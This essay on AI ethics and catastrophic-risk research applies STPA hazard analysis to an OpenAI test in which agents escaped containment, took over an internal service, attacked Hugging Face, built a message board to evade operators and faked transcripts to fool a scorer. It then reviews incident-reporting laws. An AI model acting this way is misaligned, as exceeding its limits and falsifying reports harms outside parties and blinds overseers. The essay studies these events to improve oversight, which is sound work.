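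Some analysts already combine the two communities' questions. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that Congress ask OpenAI which rules required staff to tell the company's leaders, what data the models exposed, and how often models try to get around containment in other tests. The memo doesn't ask what OpenAI owes Hugging Face, a question close to Gebru's.

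### Analysing the organisation and the machine together

System-safety engineers have methods for working through such questions in order. Older methods trace an accident back through a chain of broken parts and human errors. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson argued that these methods no longer worked for complex systems full of software, where an accident can come from how people and programs interact, even when no part has broken.

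Roel Dobbe, one of the AI Now Institute's first postdoctoral researchers, has applied her ideas to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) argues that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that the analysis must also cover where people use the system, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds from the same point of view to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of risks led by Bengio.

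Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe the four steps of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Leveson developed with John Thomas for finding hazards before they cause an accident. Their own example for the opening step is a company repairing a roof. OpenAI's July test makes a harder one:

1. **Decide what must not happen.** Analysts list losses, which are violations of something a stakeholder values, and hazards, the conditions that could lead to them. They also draw a boundary around what they can control. A roofer can put a fence on this roof but not on the neighbour's. For OpenAI, one loss would be an outsider losing control of private data, and the hazard would be a model in testing that can reach outside systems. The boundary would take in OpenAI's staff and servers but not Hugging Face's.
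2. **Draw who controls what.** A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It acts on whatever is below it in the diagram and receives feedback. OpenAI's managers set rules for its testers, the testers start and stop runs, and the sandbox restricts the agents. Alerts and transcripts travel back up.
3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** Failing to act, or acting too late, counts as well as doing the wrong thing. Here, the testers might not stop a run after agents have taken over an internal service, which would leave the agents able to reach the internet.
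4. **Work out how that could happen.** The testers might not know about the takeover, might misunderstand the alert, or might have no rule that tells them to stop. Each possibility leads to a safety requirement, such as an automatic halt whenever agents gain administrator control.

This kind of analysis can include both communities' explanations, since a model's trained persistence and a manager's tight deadline both belong in the diagram. It also partly answers what Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument", the complaint that ethics researchers' calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to carry out. STPA requires someone to turn each loss into a requirement and say who is responsible for it.

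Catastrophic-risk researchers can also use STAMP/STPA. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to AI that escapes human control, but it covers only a very simple kind of control system and doesn't compare the method with others.

The worked example above benefits from hindsight. Rismani and colleagues tested the method on three more modest systems: a program that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller, and software that turns text into images for storyboards. None of these would build a message board to get round its operators. A control diagram drawn by OpenAI in May could not have included the board, because the agents hadn't made it yet. Some agents also faked parts of their transcripts, which are the feedback the diagram relies on. Engineers are used to faulty sensors, but they seldom have to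 deal with a component that alters its own readings to get a better score. To anticipate such behavior, an analyst would need to imagine what a capable agent might try, as the catastrophic-risk community habitually does.

A company may also wrongly treat the finished analysis as a safety certificate. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which supports bringing such methods to AI, warns that the more detailed the analysis is, the more easily people will mistake passing it for being safe. The paper leaves open whether the methods will work as well for AI as they have elsewhere.

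### How small harms might add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a different bridge. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, disputes the separation behind that remark. She calls the familiar story of a sudden takeover by a superintelligence the "decisive" hypothesis, and sets beside it an "accumulative" one, which runs roughly like this:

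1. AI causes many separate harms, including manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, lost jobs and violated rights.
2. These harms interact, so each can make the others worse or harder to repair.
3. Over time they weaken the economic, political and military systems that a society relies on to recover from shocks.
4. Once those systems are weak enough, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.
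5. Humanity might never recover from the collapse.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040 in which no AI tries to take over. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information start rioting, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

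If this is right, evidence about surveillance or biased policing is also evidence about existential risk, so Hinton's own concern about that risk gives him reason to care about Gebru's research. Kasirzadeh therefore wants central oversight of the most advanced AI, to guard against a takeover, and a network of regulators who share data about smaller harms, much as financial regulators look for risks that could spread from bank to bank.

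The fifth premise is the weakest, because civilisations have collapsed before and people rebuilt. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the pandemic shows only that a disaster can spread everywhere, not that it would be permanent, and most economies were growing again within about a year. She allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the result is a catastrophe but not the end of humanity's prospects. That version is much easier to believe and would justify most of the same policies.

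The third premise also needs more evidence than Kasirzadeh gives it. Harm often prompts a repair. Replit separated its databases within days, and several states passed companion-chatbot laws within two years of Sewell Setzer's death. The argument holds only if damage builds up faster than people fix it, and nobody has measured either rate. She accepts that researchers still have to find the warning signs and test her model with simulations.

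Some catastrophic-risk writers have moved closer to her view. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), about existential risk from incremental AI development, cites her hypothesis as related work. It also points out that in 2002 Bostrom had described a slow erosion of human values as an existential risk, so the catastrophic-risk tradition was never only about sudden takeovers. Soares would still say that society may not last long enough for harms to accumulate. An ethics-focused critic could object that a wrongful arrest matters whether or not it contributes to the end of civilisation.

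### What the law counts as an incident

Legislators have mostly adopted one framing at a time. California has two laws that took effect on the same day in January 2026, each addressing one community's concerns. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from the most powerful models, and SB 243 covers companion chatbots.

SB 53 makes developers report a "critical safety incident", which can happen in four ways:

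- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

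The statute's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm O'Melveny says large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 243 follows the ethics-focused reading. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if users might otherwise think it is a person, maintain a procedure for conversations about suicide, and remind children to take breaks. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but they don't have to report individual deaths.

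New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered a model acting without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. That describes the July breach fairly well. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended law uses much the same incident categories, with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

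Article 73 of the EU's AI Act defines harm more broadly. It applies to "serious incidents" that lead, even indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. This list covers nearly everything an ethics-focused lawyer would want. But the article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or policing. In 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027.

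In the next table, we assume all four laws were in force where and when the three events happened. The Pentagon column is about Minab because a contract dispute isn't an incident under any of the laws.

| Law | Reportable event | Adam Raine | Minab | July 2026 breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | One of four critical safety incidents | Doubtful | No | No, according to a state official |
| SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals | Only within the total | No | No |
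| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Doubtful | No | Probably not |
| Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Probably not | No | Probably not |

None of the four laws would clearly have required anyone to report any of the three events.

Whether SB 53 covers Adam's death depends partly on what "loss of control" means. Soares, who thinks ChatGPT did something its makers never intended, could argue that OpenAI had lost control of it. The Raines' claim that it worked as designed would suggest that OpenAI had not. GPT-4o might also fall below the law's computing-power threshold. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If those messages counted as crisis referrals under SB 243, his case would appear in the state's figures only as more than 100 instances of the safeguard working.

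The Minab strike killed more than 50 people, but humans approved it, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government. UN investigators have questioned whether the strike was lawful, so a lawyer could contest that exclusion, but would still have to show that Claude contributed. The EU AI Act exempts military systems altogether.

Jonathan Snow, an official in California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the July breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI, which studies law and AI, agreed that three of the four reporting categories did not apply and was doubtful about the fourth, which covers deception. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he may not have known that agents had faked parts of their transcripts. The faked transcripts strengthen the argument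 for deception, but the agents were apparently trying to fool a scorer, and a lawyer would have to show that this also subverted OpenAI's monitoring.

In EU law, Article 55 fits the breach better than Article 73. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the accompanying voluntary code counts serious cybersecurity breaches as such incidents. It is less clear how this applies to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

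Before writing SB 53, State Senator Scott Wiener wrote a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed it. SB 1047 and New York's original bill used the same language about a model acting without a user's request. Legislators in both states therefore had a definition that fitted the breach but ended up with one that probably didn't.

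Lowering the reporting threshold and asking better questions would both help. Covino and colleagues complain that even when the state laws apply, they require little more than a summary. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from public records requests, although the state will publish anonymised totals from 2027. A form with the six questions above would be only slightly longer, and officials would learn from it who decided to continue the test and whether anyone had warned the people it affected.

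### Where the communities have worked together

The two communities have cooperated most easily when they wanted to stop the same thing. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amba Kak, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, testified against the idea in Congress. The Future of Life Institute and Encode, the youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 53, also campaigned against it. Both communities could oppose the ban without agreeing on which state laws were worth keeping. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, but many state officials and child-safety groups had also opposed it, so it's hard to say how much difference the two communities made.

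Groups from both communities have also filed a complaint together. In January 2025, Tech Justice Law, Encode and the Young People's Alliance asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the marketing and design of Replika, a companion app. Encode is better known for its work on catastrophic risk, but it could support a complaint about manipulative design without first deciding whether AI might cause human extinction.

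Thirteen people wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should implement SB 53. Marta Ziosi now works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies how AI affects people and society. Kevin Wei and Sophie Williams are at GovAI, which grew out of Oxford's research on the long-term risks of AI. The report recommends that California make sure developers give the government enough information about serious incidents, and that it prepare for AI that automates its own development. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point to another shared institution, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

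After the July breach, three legislators called on AI companies to agree to a voluntary safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They were Wiener, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Daniel Didech of Illinois. They described the behaviour as "a warning shot to us all". Their request was modest, since legislators can also propose binding rules.

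### Reasons not to build bridges

The most serious worry is that a company or a better-connected community might co-opt the language of justice and accountability without changing what it does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this danger, and a suspicious reader will notice that Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind as well as Carnegie Mellon. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and two Coefficient Giving. These moves show how easily people go between judging the companies and working for them, though they don't show that anyone softened the report.

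There is a little evidence that papers bridging the two fields give less attention to power. Among the ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as confrontational, 7 of 26 discussed public oversight with real authority, compared with 1 of the 21 ethics papers that tried to bridge the fields. These numbers are small, so the difference could be due to chance, and 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridged the fields did discuss such oversight. Still, an ethics researcher who joins a bridging project has reason to check that the final draft still includes independent audits and enforceable rules.

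Unequal funding makes co-option easier. DAIR began with $3.7 million from several foundations, while Coefficient Giving has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on risks from advanced AI. Comparing one small institute with a large funder exaggerates the gap between the communities, but no good comparison of their total budgets seems to exist. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open how far funding encourages confrontation or cooperation. Joint projects could at least disclose their funders and give each side its own budget, so neither has to ask the other for money.

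A merger could also cause both communities to lose some of their methods. Ethics researchers interview workers and involve affected people in design, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers study how models work internally. If one group controlled the journals and grants, the other's methods might disappear. This is a good argument against merging, but a weaker one against sharing problems, which is all that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose. Among the papers that engaged with both fields, they found only six on whether AI systems that seem safe individually are safe together. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, so both communities have reason to study this question. Investigators could preserve both sets of methods by having each group answer the six questions separately before they compare answers.

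Open confrontation can also help by showing which evidence people take seriously and whom they treat as an expert. Khlaaf's public complaint about Mythos identified the same error rates that Anthropic later published, although nobody has shown that she caused their publication. If she had asked privately, she might have received only a private answer. Confrontation did less good in 2023, when people used the phrase "spicy autocorrect" in place of an argument.

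Critics can take part in a shared investigation and remain confrontational. A joint inquiry into the July breach could have met Khlaaf's demands for independence and system logs while using what the METR and Redwood researchers know about how agents behave. Khlaaf could still have published a dissent.
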